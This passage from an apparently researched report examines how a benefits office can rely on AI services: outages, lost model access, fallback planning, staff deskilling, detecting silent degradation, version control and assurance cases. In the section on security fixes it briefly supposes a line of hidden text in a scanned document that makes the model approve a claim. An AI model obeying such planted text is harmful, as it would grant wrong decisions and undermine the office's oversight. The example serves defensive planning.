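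Most interruptions are short or partial. Anthropic listed incidents on ten of the 14 days from 12 to 25 August, and many of these were increased error rates on some of its models. An outage on 28 April lasted 78 minutes. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) lists Claude for Government among the affected services, so buying the version meant for public bodies did not protect them from the outage.

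A more accurate model would not prevent most of these failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the main cause of those affecting language models. The time needed to contain them differed markedly from that for other cloud services, so an office should not base its expected repair times on ordinary software. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations, none of which concerns whether the model's answers are right.

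On the morning of 3 September 2026 in California, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and Grok's developer SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologised to "compute partners" affected by its outage.

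No one has confirmed a common cause of the outages, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the three companies share a dependency that outsiders cannot see. One overlapping morning is weak evidence that they do, but it is a good reason for an office to ask a second supplier which company's data centres the supplier rents.

### Losing access without an outage

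Customers can lose access to a model even when the supplier's computers are working. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access on 1 July, after about 18 days. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

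Anthropic reported 99.46% availability for a 90-day period that included the whole suspension. That figure allows about 12 hours of downtime, but Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 400 hours. The API was up because the company's other models kept working. An office that buys a service with a promise of 99.5% availability should check whether the promise covers the particular model it has tested.

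Few institutions had probably built routine work on a model that was three days old, and those that had could have switched to an older Claude model. But the order took effect without notice, so an institution that had not already tested the older model on its own cases would have had to choose between an untested system and none. OpenAI was also affected. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that it was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An office outside the United States that relies on two American suppliers could therefore lose both for the same political reason, even if the suppliers share no computing infrastructure.

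Companies can also withdraw access for commercial reasons. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated 28 August, gave notice that the company intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a programming tool, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI said it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. According to Shah and Kalia of Reuters, the change of ownership gave OpenAI a limited period in which to cancel. Institutions that used Cursor had no part in the dispute and could do little about it.

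The notice was 76 days, the longest the contract provided for. If the benefits office had 76 days to replace its model and wanted to repeat its 30,000-claim test on the new one, it would need about 29 officers checking decisions full time. The office would face the same calculation if a supplier retired an old model, but it can anticipate that and ask for a minimum notice period in the contract.

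### Classifying what the office depends on

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, offers a method for planning for such losses, the AI Resilience Framework. It has five steps:

1. List every AI component that each important service relies on, including those inside purchased software.
2. Classify each one by criticality, meaning how badly the service suffers without it, and by how easily the institution could manage without it.
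3. Set an impact tolerance, the greatest disruption the service may suffer. For AI, Shelby would extend this from time without service to wrong output, since a model can keep responding while its answers get worse.
4. Prepare a fallback and rehearse it.
5. Add up the dependencies on each supplier. Several tools that are unimportant on their own may all stop together.

In the second step, Shelby calls a component "substitutable" if another model could replace it with acceptable effort, "degradable" if staff or simpler software could take over within the impact tolerance, and "irreducible" if neither is possible. The combinations produce four tiers. The office's examples are invented.

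| Tier | Dependency | Treatment | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical, no alternative | Assurance from the supplier, an exit plan, attention from the board, and work to create an alternative | The claims AI, if no one else can decide claims in time |
| 2 | Critical, with an alternative | Rehearse the fallback regularly | The claims AI, with enough trained staff or a tested second model |
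| 3 | Less critical, no alternative | Monitor it in case the office comes to rely on it more | A model that reads old handwritten files for research |
| 4 | Less critical, replaceable | Ordinary monitoring | The drafting assistant |

The claims AI appears twice because its tier depends on whether staff can take over its work. In Shelby's example, a bank's chatbot is in Tier 2 as long as a staffed call centre can take over. If managers cut the call centre because the chatbot works so well, the chatbot moves towards Tier 1, even though nobody has changed it. Shelby does not count a fallback as a control if it is "documented but not resourced".

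The framework is a proposal illustrated with three stylised examples, and Shelby presents no evidence that firms using it recover faster. Its categories are also coarse. They depend mostly on the condition "within the impact tolerance", which an institution can't check until it has put numbers on both the tolerance and the fallback.

### What financial regulators require

Shelby's vocabulary comes from financial regulation, where firms already have to make such plans. British rules require a firm to identify its important business services, set an impact tolerance for each, map the resources each depends on, and show that it can stay within the tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. These duties have applied in full since the transition period ended in 2025. The Financial Conduct Authority has said that the duties cover AI like any other technology and that it does not plan separate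 AI rules.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems, test their resilience, classify and report incidents, and control the risks from suppliers. All of these duties cover AI systems that support a financial service. The act also sets up oversight of technology suppliers that many firms depend on.

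Britain has a similar power. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators published the accompanying rules in November 2024. In July 2026, Shelby still described the designation of major AI and cloud companies as something commentators expected. Such oversight can reveal a dependency that no single bank could see, because each knows only its own contracts, but it does not give a bank a replacement model when its supplier fails.

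These laws apply to financial firms, but a benefits office could adopt their method too. Shelby contrasts them with rules such as the EU's AI Act, which mainly require systems to be safe, fair and properly overseen. A system could meet those requirements and still leave an institution unable to work without it.

### Thirteen days without the AI

The benefits office has 40 staff who can decide claims by hand. Each completes 14 a day, so together they clear 560. If the office lost its AI for the length of the Fable 5 suspension, counting from Monday 15 June to Wednesday 1 July, staff would have to decide claims by hand for 13 working days, and the queue would grow by 1,440 claims a day to 18,720.

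Someone who applied at the end of those 13 days would be behind more than 33 working days of manual work. If the office's impact tolerance is a wait of five working days, the office would exceed it by the end of the second day, when the queue passes five days' work. To stay within the tolerance throughout, the office needs enough staff to clear c claims a day, where the backlog of 13 × (2,000 − c) is no more than 5c. The minimum is about 1,444 claims a day, which takes 104 people.

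The office can do much better with the 40 staff it has if they decide the most urgent claims first. If 700 of the day's claims come from people with no other income and staff decide only those, that queue grows by 140 a day. After 13 days it reaches 1,820 claims, a little over three days' work. It would not exceed the five-day limit until the AI had been unavailable for 20 working days. The other 1,300 claimants a day would get no decision in the meantime. That may be tolerable for people with some income, but the office should set a limit for them too. It also needs a way to identify the 700 urgent claims without the AI, such as a question on the claim form.

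Caseworkers filling in for the AI would also make mistakes. At the assumed 3% error rate, they would make serious errors in 218 of the 7,280 claims they decided, over four times what the target allows in a year. An office that wants to stay open during an interruption has to accept a higher error rate for that period and say so in advance, or its managers will have to choose between accuracy and speed when the queue is already growing.

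Recovery can be quick if the AI returns unchanged, because it could propose decisions for the whole backlog overnight. The guard described earlier holds about 130 of every 2,000 claims, so staff would have some 1,200 extra claims to review, roughly two days' work for all 40 of them. But the service may be different when it returns. Fable 5 came back with an additional safety filter, and requests that the filter blocks go to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

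### Whether staff still know how

All of this assumes that 40 people who have spent their days checking an AI's proposals can still decide 14 claims each without it. The best-known evidence on this kind of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

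The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, the study was observational and did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so changes in workload or in which patients were examined without AI could account for some of the difference. The results also do not separate lost skill from reduced attention, and attention might recover after a few days of working unaided. The doctors were experienced, so the study does not cover recruits who never learned to work without AI. Those recruits may be the greater problem for an office after five or ten years.

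Spotting a growth on a screen is a different task from applying benefit rules, so the office has to measure how its own staff perform without the AI. Each of the 40 could spend one day a month deciding claims from the documents alone, while the AI decides the same claims separately. This would take about 5% of their time, or two full-time posts. At 14 claims each, it would produce 560 unaided decisions a month, enough to show whether their speed had fallen to ten claims a day. If it had, the backlog after 13 days without the AI would be 20,800 claims instead of 18,720.

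In addition to a monthly exercise spread over 40 desks, the office needs to switch the AI off for a whole day occasionally. Some problems would show up only then, such as manual forms that are out of date or tax records that open only through the AI's own software.

### Paying for a backup

The office could close the gap by hiring the 64 extra staff, keeping a second supplier's model ready, or running an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published) on its own machines. Costs vary too much for general figures, but invented ones show how the options differ. If each officer costs £40,000 a year in total, the extra staff would cost £2.56 million a year and have little to do in a normal month.

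A second model is much cheaper if the office accepts a looser standard for emergencies. The 3,000-claim test to show that the model makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 claims would cost about £24,000 in officers' time. A standby service that passed it could decide all 26,000 claims over 13 days with fewer than about 26 serious errors, far fewer than staff would make on a quarter of them. The office would have to repeat the test whenever the second supplier changed its model, and it would also pay for some regular use to check that the connection still worked.

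Shelby recommends an interface that lets an institution replace one supplier's model with another's without rewriting its software. This solves only part of the problem, since a prompt tuned for one model may work poorly with another. An institution can also use several suppliers and still depend on each of them. Cursor also had problems on 3 September, which it blamed on the failures of Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

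Two suppliers that are each available 99.5% of the time would be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year if their outages were independent, but for about 44 hours if their outages always coincided.

An open-weight model on the office's own machines avoids most of the shared causes of failure. No supplier can switch it off remotely or change it without the office's knowledge, so test results stay valid for longer. The load is modest. If one machine needs 30 seconds per claim, two could decide a day's claims in a little over eight hours. However, the office must secure and repair the system itself, and a small team may well keep it running less reliably than a large company would. Lower reliability matters less for a standby, provided the machines are working on the day the main supplier fails.

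For this office, the most sensible arrangement is probably a tested standby model together with the 40 staff and the rule that puts people without income first. The standby can handle more claims than any number of staff the office could afford. But the office may have to switch off its AI because the AI has been misapplying a rule, and a standby with the same instructions would probably misapply it too. In that case, only caseworkers who still know how to decide a claim could keep the service running.

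## Detecting quiet degradation and controlling change

Silent degradation occurs when an AI system keeps answering on time but makes more mistakes. Staff notice an outage within minutes, but this kind of failure may go unnoticed for weeks. Shelby compares it to what engineers of large computer networks call grey failure, in which a component keeps running but doesn't work properly. In Shelby's example, a lender attracts a new group of customers and its credit model misjudges them. The model still scores every application promptly, so the lender's availability figures look perfect while its decisions get worse.

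The benefits office could run into the same trouble in at least four ways:

- The claimants change. A large employer adopts a payslip layout that the model misreads.
- The rules change. Parliament raises the income limit in April, and the system goes on applying the old one.
- The supplier updates the model. The new version is better on average but worse at reading tables.
- The model stays the same, but a bug in the computers or software that run it spoils some of its answers.

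### Three bugs in one month

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case of the last kind, in which three bugs in the company's infrastructure lowered the quality of Claude's answers.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing bug starts sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs |
| Early August | Users report worse answers, but Anthropic cannot tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback |
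| 25–26 August | New software brings two more bugs. One occasionally puts Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other can discard the likeliest next word |
| 29 August | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads its workload sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jump |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2–4 September | Anthropic reverses the change behind the stray characters, starts to release a routing fix, and reverses the word-selection change for one model |
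| 12 September | Anthropic reverses the word-selection change for a second model, after noticing users' complaints about it |
| 16–18 September | The routing fix reaches the last platforms |

Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. Its usual tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the test scores were noisy. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with a routine change made that day.

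The harm was less even than the overall percentages suggest. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly. On Google's cloud platform, the routing bug affected fewer than one request in 200,000.

The word-selection bug came from a repair. In December 2024, engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most likely word, and they added a workaround. In August they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, so they removed the workaround, which exposed a different bug it had been hiding. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next. This closely matches Littlewood and Strigini's warning that a repair can introduce a new fault.

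In its own account, Anthropic reports how many requests were misrouted but not how many answers were wrong. If, to take an invented figure, the model got 10% of misrouted claims seriously wrong instead of 2%, an office's daily errors before any checks would have risen from 40 to about 41 at first, a change too small to detect from daily counts. If misrouting had stayed at its worst hourly rate for a whole day, they would have risen to about 66.

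### How long an audit takes

The most direct way to detect silent degradation is to check a random sample of live decisions. Suppose officers pick 100 of each day's 2,000 decisions, work out the right answers before seeing the system's, and compare the two. This would take four to five full-time officers.

Suppose also that the office still uses the layered design that lets through serious errors on 0.2% of claims, or four a day, and that the rate then doubles to 0.4%. After 30 working days, the officers have checked 3,000 decisions and found about 12 serious errors, instead of the six expected at the old rate. By then, about 120 more people have received a wrong decision.

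Even 12 errors are not conclusive, because the count varies by chance. The office has to choose how many errors will trigger an alarm:

| Alarm after | False alarm in 30 days at the old rate | Chance of catching the doubling within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 9 errors | 15% | 84% |
| 10 errors | 8% | 76% |
| 12 errors | 2% | 54% |

With a sequential test, the office doesn't have to wait for the end of a fixed period. One common version, CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), keeps a running score. The office adds 1 for each serious error the officers find in the audit and subtracts 0.29 for each day's batch of 100 decisions, but never lets the score fall below zero. The officers find 0.2 errors a day on average at the old rate and 0.4 at the doubled rate, so the score usually stays near zero until the service gets worse and then tends to climb.

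If the office raises an alarm when the score passes 4, it can expect a false alarm about once a year. It will detect the doubling after 27 working days on average, by which time about 107 more people will have received wrong decisions. Raising the threshold to 5 makes false alarms less than half as frequent, but detection then takes 35 days and that number rises to about 140. Pan and colleagues recommend choosing between such tests by weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of delay.

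A sudden collapse harms nearly as many people before the alarm as quiet degradation does. If the error rate jumps tenfold to 2%, the score passes 4 in under three days, but about 90 extra people have already received wrong decisions. The officers check only one decision in 20, so about 100 errors have to occur before they find five. To catch a failure after fewer errors, the office has to check a larger share of decisions or find a quicker signal.

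A service that rarely makes serious errors is even harder to audit. If the office met its target of one serious error in 10,000 claims and the rate then doubled, the same kind of test would take more than two years to detect the increase.

### Quicker signals

Staff can spot some warning signs without working out the right answer. The office can count how many claims arrive with each payslip layout, in each language and for each kind of benefit. If a layout goes from 1% of claims to 10%, its daily count rises from 20 to 200, and staff can see the change the next morning. They still have to find out whether the system reads that layout correctly. Counting inputs would not have revealed Anthropic's bugs, since users were sending the same kinds of request as before.

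The office can also track refusals, how many claims its guard holds, and how often caseworkers overrule the AI. These numbers respond to more kinds of trouble, but they can also rise for good reasons. For example, a stricter benefit rule should produce more refusals.

To tell whether the system has changed or the claimants have, the office can rerun the same 500 old claims every night. Pan and colleagues list errors on such "sentinel" cases among the signs of drift. The claims must go through the same servers as live ones, each as a separate request, because a bug like Anthropic's could send all of a conversation to either the wrong server or the right one. Officers must also update the expected answers whenever the law changes, or a system that still applies last year's income limit will be scored as correct.

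An office can collect plenty of figures and still miss failures. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, distinguishes failures that monitoring the available signals could reveal from those it could not. A payslip misreading that contradicts the tax record belongs to the first group. If no second record of the claimant's income exists, the misreading may belong to the second, and the office then needs a new source of information rather than closer monitoring of the signals it has.

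Customers can sometimes detect that a supplier has changed a model even if they don't measure the model's accuracy. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that suppliers can make behind the same interface, including further training, new hidden instructions, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tests for such changes by requesting a single token, roughly a short word, and recording the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens. The test costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods.

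*Log Probability Tracking* reports hourly checks of 189 services from ten providers over more than four months, which identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Choosing an open-weight model therefore does little to keep it fixed unless the office also runs the model itself. The method shows only that something has probably changed, and the new version may be better.

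### Pinning, comparing and rolling back

Version pinning means requesting one named version of a model, so that a newer one does not replace it automatically. The office should also pin its own prompts, benefit rules and guard, and record all the versions with every decision.

Pinning a model version controls less than it appears to, and would not have prevented the bugs of August 2025, which were in the infrastructure around the models. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more changes that had made answers worse in Claude Code and related products. The API was unaffected.

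The first was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, then reversed the decision after users complained. The second was a bug. The tool was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour, but it kept clearing it at every later turn, so Claude kept losing track of why it had done things. This change had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. The third was an instruction to keep answers short. It passed weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one.

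Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations seven months earlier, but users again helped the company find the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), one of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching first towards editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but her audit still shows what customers can learn from their own logs.

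Before accepting a new version, the office can run a regression test, which checks whether anything that used to work no longer does. Comparing the two versions claim by claim is much more sensitive than comparing their error totals. Suppose the old version gets 100 of 5,000 old claims seriously wrong and the new one gets 120 wrong. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. But if 80 of the errors fall on the same claims, the new version fixes 20 errors and introduces 40. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about one time in 70. The office can also read the 40 claims that only the new version gets wrong to see what they have in common.

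A limited release then exposes few people to the new version while the office learns more about it. Suppose the new version decides 200 claims a day, the officers audit 100 of them, and its error rate is 0.4% instead of 0.2%. The sequential test still takes 27 days on average, but only about 11 extra people receive wrong decisions, compared with 107 if the new version decided all 2,000 daily claims. The office needs more officers during the trial because it must also keep auditing the other 1,800 claims.

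If the alarm sounds, the office can roll back to the old version within minutes, provided it has kept that version ready. Rolling back does not recall letters already sent, and after 27 days of full use a bad version would have decided 54,000 claims. If each claim's record shows which version decided it, the office can rerun the affected claims through the old version and have officers examine the ones where the answers differ. Rollback fails if the old version does not include the current benefit rules, in which case caseworkers have to take over.

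### Deciding on changes in advance

In the United States, a company that significantly changes an authorised medical device generally needs a new authorisation, which is awkward for software whose makers retrain it regularly. A law of December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a device together with a plan for changing it. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out three parts for such a plan:

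- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks fixed beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of how the tests will control the risks

A company can make a listed change without new authorisation if it follows the protocol, but probably needs authorisation if it departs from it. The FDA advises companies to list only a few changes that they can test, to keep test data separate from training data, and to tell users what has changed. These are recommendations, though the law behind them is binding.

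The benefits office could ask whoever set its safety target to approve a similar plan. The plan might let the office adopt the supplier's next version if it passes the claim-by-claim comparison and 30 days of limited release without an alarm. Letting the AI decide claims from self-employed people would need new approval, because that would change what the system is for.

An error budget limits changes differently, by treating the failures that the target allows as an amount the team can use up. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) presents a version from Google for an imaginary online game. If 99.9% of requests must succeed and the game receives a million requests in four weeks, the budget is 1,000 errors. Once the errors of the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts every change except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. Any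 incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of the team's outages to changes, so pausing them removes a major source of failure.

The policy works less well for wrong decisions, because the office doesn't see most of them. The office's target allows four serious errors in every 40,000 claims, which is four weeks' work. The officers audit 2,000 of those claims. Even if the service exactly meets the target, they will find at least one error in 18% of four-week periods, so halting changes after one error would often be needless. But if the office waited for two, it would miss a fivefold rise in the error rate about three times in four. A four-week budget suits failures that a program can count in full, such as wrong appeal deadlines. For serious errors, the office needs a longer window, perhaps a year, and should use the quicker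 signals in the meantime.

Halting changes can also prolong the harm if the cause lies outside the system. If an employer's new payslips are causing the errors, for example, the office needs to change the system quickly.

### Reporting failures and correcting causes

Reliability engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). For example, when an appeal reveals a misread payslip, staff record the claim, the harm and the versions in use. Engineers trace the cause, repair it, and look for other claimants it affected. They then compare the failure rate before and after the repair, as Pan and colleagues recommend, because closing the report does not prove the repair worked.

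That comparison requires usage figures. In Pan and colleagues' data on self-driving cars, Waymo reported 224 occasions when a car left autonomous mode and Zoox reported 58. But Waymo's cars had driven far more, so its rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, while Zoox's was 0.593, about seven times as high. An office can also be misled if it looks only at the number of complaints about its AI. If complaints fall from 40 a month to 30 while the number of claims the AI decides falls from 42,000 to 21,000, the complaint rate has risen by half.

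Even the complaint rate depends on how easy it is to complain. A new web form might double the number of reports with no increase in errors, which is one reason to continue the random audit as well.

Public incident collections are also limited to failures that somebody has discovered. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning that monitoring showed nothing unusual. The sample is small, and it includes the Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional software. It cannot show what share of all AI failures are silent, because it leaves out the ones nobody found. Pan and colleagues propose that registries publish how much each system is used as well as what went wrong.

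### Freezing or updating

A long test can do more harm than it prevents, because it delays improvements. Suppose a new version would halve the office's serious errors from 0.2% to 0.1%, avoiding two wrong decisions every working day. Testing it for 30 working days before release would then allow 60 wrong decisions that the new version would have avoided. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the new version would instead double the errors, and the office would need 27 working days to notice, releasing it immediately would add about 11 wrong decisions on average.

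If the new version could do something much worse, such as stopping thousands of existing payments in one night, the office should limit what any new version can do before deciding how long to test it. A daily cap on how many payments the system may stop would make a quick release much safer.

Security fixes have to be made faster than other changes. Suppose someone discovers that a line of hidden text in a scanned document makes the model approve a claim. Once the trick spreads, last month's error rate is a poor predictor of next month's, because people are now looking for the weakness. Rolling back a faulty security fix would reopen the hole, so the office may have to send the affected kind of document to caseworkers instead.

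Long freezes also make the eventual update riskier. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep working during a freeze, their changes pile up, and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows when the freeze ends. Similarly, if an office skips a year of updates and the new version then gets a claim wrong, it will be hard to tell which of the year's changes is responsible, and the supplier may be about to retire the old version anyway.

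A reasonable compromise is to keep each pinned version for three months, then update after the claim-by-claim comparison and a limited release. The office could install security fixes within days, after rerunning the old claims overnight, and double the usual number of audits for the next month. Repeating the full 30,000-claim test every quarter would still take too many checkers, so for most versions the office would have to rely partly on evidence from earlier versions and explain why that evidence still applies.

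## Justifying reliance with an assurance case

An office that accepts a new model partly on evidence from an older one has to set out its reasons. Engineers do this in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is fit for a stated use. When the argument concerns safety, they call it a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, the nuclear industry used safety cases first, followed by Britain's railways, petrochemical plants and armed forces.

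A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the guard checks every decision before the letter goes out". Evidence is a record of what somebody observed or measured, such as a test report. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence establishes the claim, usually through smaller claims. An assumption is a claim the office accepts without proof, such as "the tax authority updates its records every month".

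### A small case for the benefits office

The benefits office lets the AI decide only the 300,000 claims a year in which official records confirm every relevant fact. Its top claim is that no more than one of these decisions in 10,000 is seriously wrong, which allows 30 a year. Three smaller claims support it:

- The AI gets no more than 1% of these claims seriously wrong. The supplier tested it on 10,000 claims and found 35 serious errors.
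- The guard misses no more than one in 100 of the AI's errors. The office planted 300 errors, and the guard stopped them all.
- Every decision passes through the guard. Engineers inspected the mailing system and found no way around it.

Multiplying 1% by one in 100 gives one in 10,000, but the case still has a gap. A reviewer notices in the supplier's report that the supplier tested last year's model, on claims from a region where most employers use the same payroll software. The report doesn't rule out that the current model gets 2% of this office's claims wrong, in which case 60 people a year would receive seriously wrong decisions instead of 30. This doubt defeats the top claim, even though the evidence about the guard and the mailing system is as good as before.

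The office can answer the doubt by running the current model on 3,000 of its own old claims of this kind. Suppose it finds 15 serious errors, or 0.5%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably below 0.8%, so the first claim is supported again, now by the office's own evidence. If it found 45 errors instead, the office would have to improve the guard, narrow the group of claims further or abandon the top claim.

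### The steps of Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a stricter way of building such cases. It allows only five kinds of argument step, so that case writers have less freedom to improvise.

| Step | What it does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "The service is accurate enough" becomes "no more than one serious error in 10,000 claims" |
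| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | A claim about all letters becomes one about posted letters and one about emails |
| Calculation | Derives one figure from others | 1% of claims times one error in 100 |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another | Results on old claims stand in for results on new ones |
| Evidence incorporation | Ties a claim to a record | The test report shows 15 serious errors in 3,000 claims |

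Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, which means that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. In many assurance cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one likely, which leaves a gap where a doubt can go unnoticed. The office's multiplication, for example, guarantees the result only if every wrong decision starts with a mistake by the AI. Under Assurance 2.0, the office would have to write this condition down as a side-claim and find evidence for it. Where a deductive step is impossible, the office would have to mark the gap and give it special attention.

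They also have to search for defeaters, which are recorded doubts about any part of the case. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence fails to justify the claim, such as the reviewer's point about the supplier's test. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as 60 serious errors in the office's own 3,000 claims. The office must refute each defeater, change the system or the case to deal with it, or openly accept it as a residual risk. It keeps the refuted ones on file because a later evaluator may have the same doubt, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out.

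The case is finished when no credible new information would change the conclusion. This standard is hard to meet in an office whose claimants and rules keep changing, so the top claim has to state the conditions under which it holds.

### Weighing a piece of evidence

In Assurance 2.0, evidence must help tell whether a claim is true or false, as well as agree with it. One measure of the evidence's weight, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and *b* is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The weight is zero when the evidence is equally likely either way.

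An assurance case might state that the current model gets no more than 1% of this office's claims seriously wrong. The supplier's test, which ran the old model on the other region's claims, would probably have gone well whether or not that statement is true. If the office puts the probability of a good result at 90% if the statement is true and 75% if it is false, the supplier's test has a weight of 0.09. For the office's own test, the probabilities might be 80% and 5%, which gives a weight of 0.88.

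These figures are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby advise against using numbers in most cases. They consider "low", "medium" and "high" enough to expose weak evidence. In their example, engineers have validated a tool for judging test results, but only against the previous version of a system whose requirements have since changed. The validation looks like strong evidence until the engineers ask what it shows about the changed requirements and conclude that it is "of no value" without further information.

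### How rarely the system fails, and how sure anyone can be

An assurance case has to show how rarely the system fails and how confident people can be in that estimate, two judgements that are easy to confuse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecast. "It will be sunny all day tomorrow" is a claim about the weather. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, listeners can be 95% confident in this one, but that figure describes the reliability of the forecasting, not the weather.

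The same evidence justifies less confidence in a more ambitious claim about a system. The office's 30,000 error-free claims give it 99% confidence in a failure rate below about one in 6,500, 95% confidence in a rate below one in 10,000, and only 63% confidence in a rate below one in 30,000.

These percentages account only for sampling error. The office may also doubt whether its officers judged the claims correctly, or whether the engineers missed a route in the mailing system. If every part of a case must be true and the doubts are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each part. Barrett and colleagues applied this rule to a small fragment of a safety case with seven parts. For 95% confidence in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, which they think would be very hard to achieve. With 99% confidence in each of 20 parts, confidence in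 the whole case would be only 82%.

Supporting the same claim with different lines of argument could improve these figures, but the calculations are doubtful. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods of calculating confidence in an assurance case and showed that all of them can produce implausible results. The numbers are more useful for finding the weakest part of a case than for deciding whether to launch a service.

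Another approach counts resolved doubts, or defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that a case with ten recorded defeaters, nine of them resolved, scores 9|10. If the doubt about the supplier's test had been the only one of ten left unresolved, the office's case would have scored 9|10 even though its top claim was unsupported. An author could also raise the score by adding trivial doubts and resolving them.

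### What a supplier's evidence leaves out

Even if the supplier's report is truthful, it supports only what Bloomfield and Rushby call a measured claim, that the old model made 35 serious errors on 10,000 particular claims. The office needs a useful claim, about the current model and the office's own claimants. Getting from the measured claim to the useful one is a substitution step, which depends on facts the supplier usually doesn't have, such as which payslip layouts are common locally and what this office counts as a serious error.

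In their position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to give the organisations that bear the risk access to assurance material, and a way to connect their own checks. An office has the most power to obtain these things before it signs the contract, which should secure at least the following:

- the full test report, including the mix of claims, the definition of an error and the exact model version
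- access to each new version before it goes live, with enough time to test it
- notice of changes to anything that can affect the answers, including hidden instructions
- the right to keep its own records of inputs and outputs and to show them to an independent examiner
- prompt reports of serious errors that other customers have found

A supplier may have good reason to withhold its test claims, since they could contain other people's personal data. An examiner bound by confidentiality could then inspect them and report how closely they resemble the office's own claims. A small office may have too little bargaining power to get any of this, but several offices buying together might have enough.

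### England's clinical safety standards

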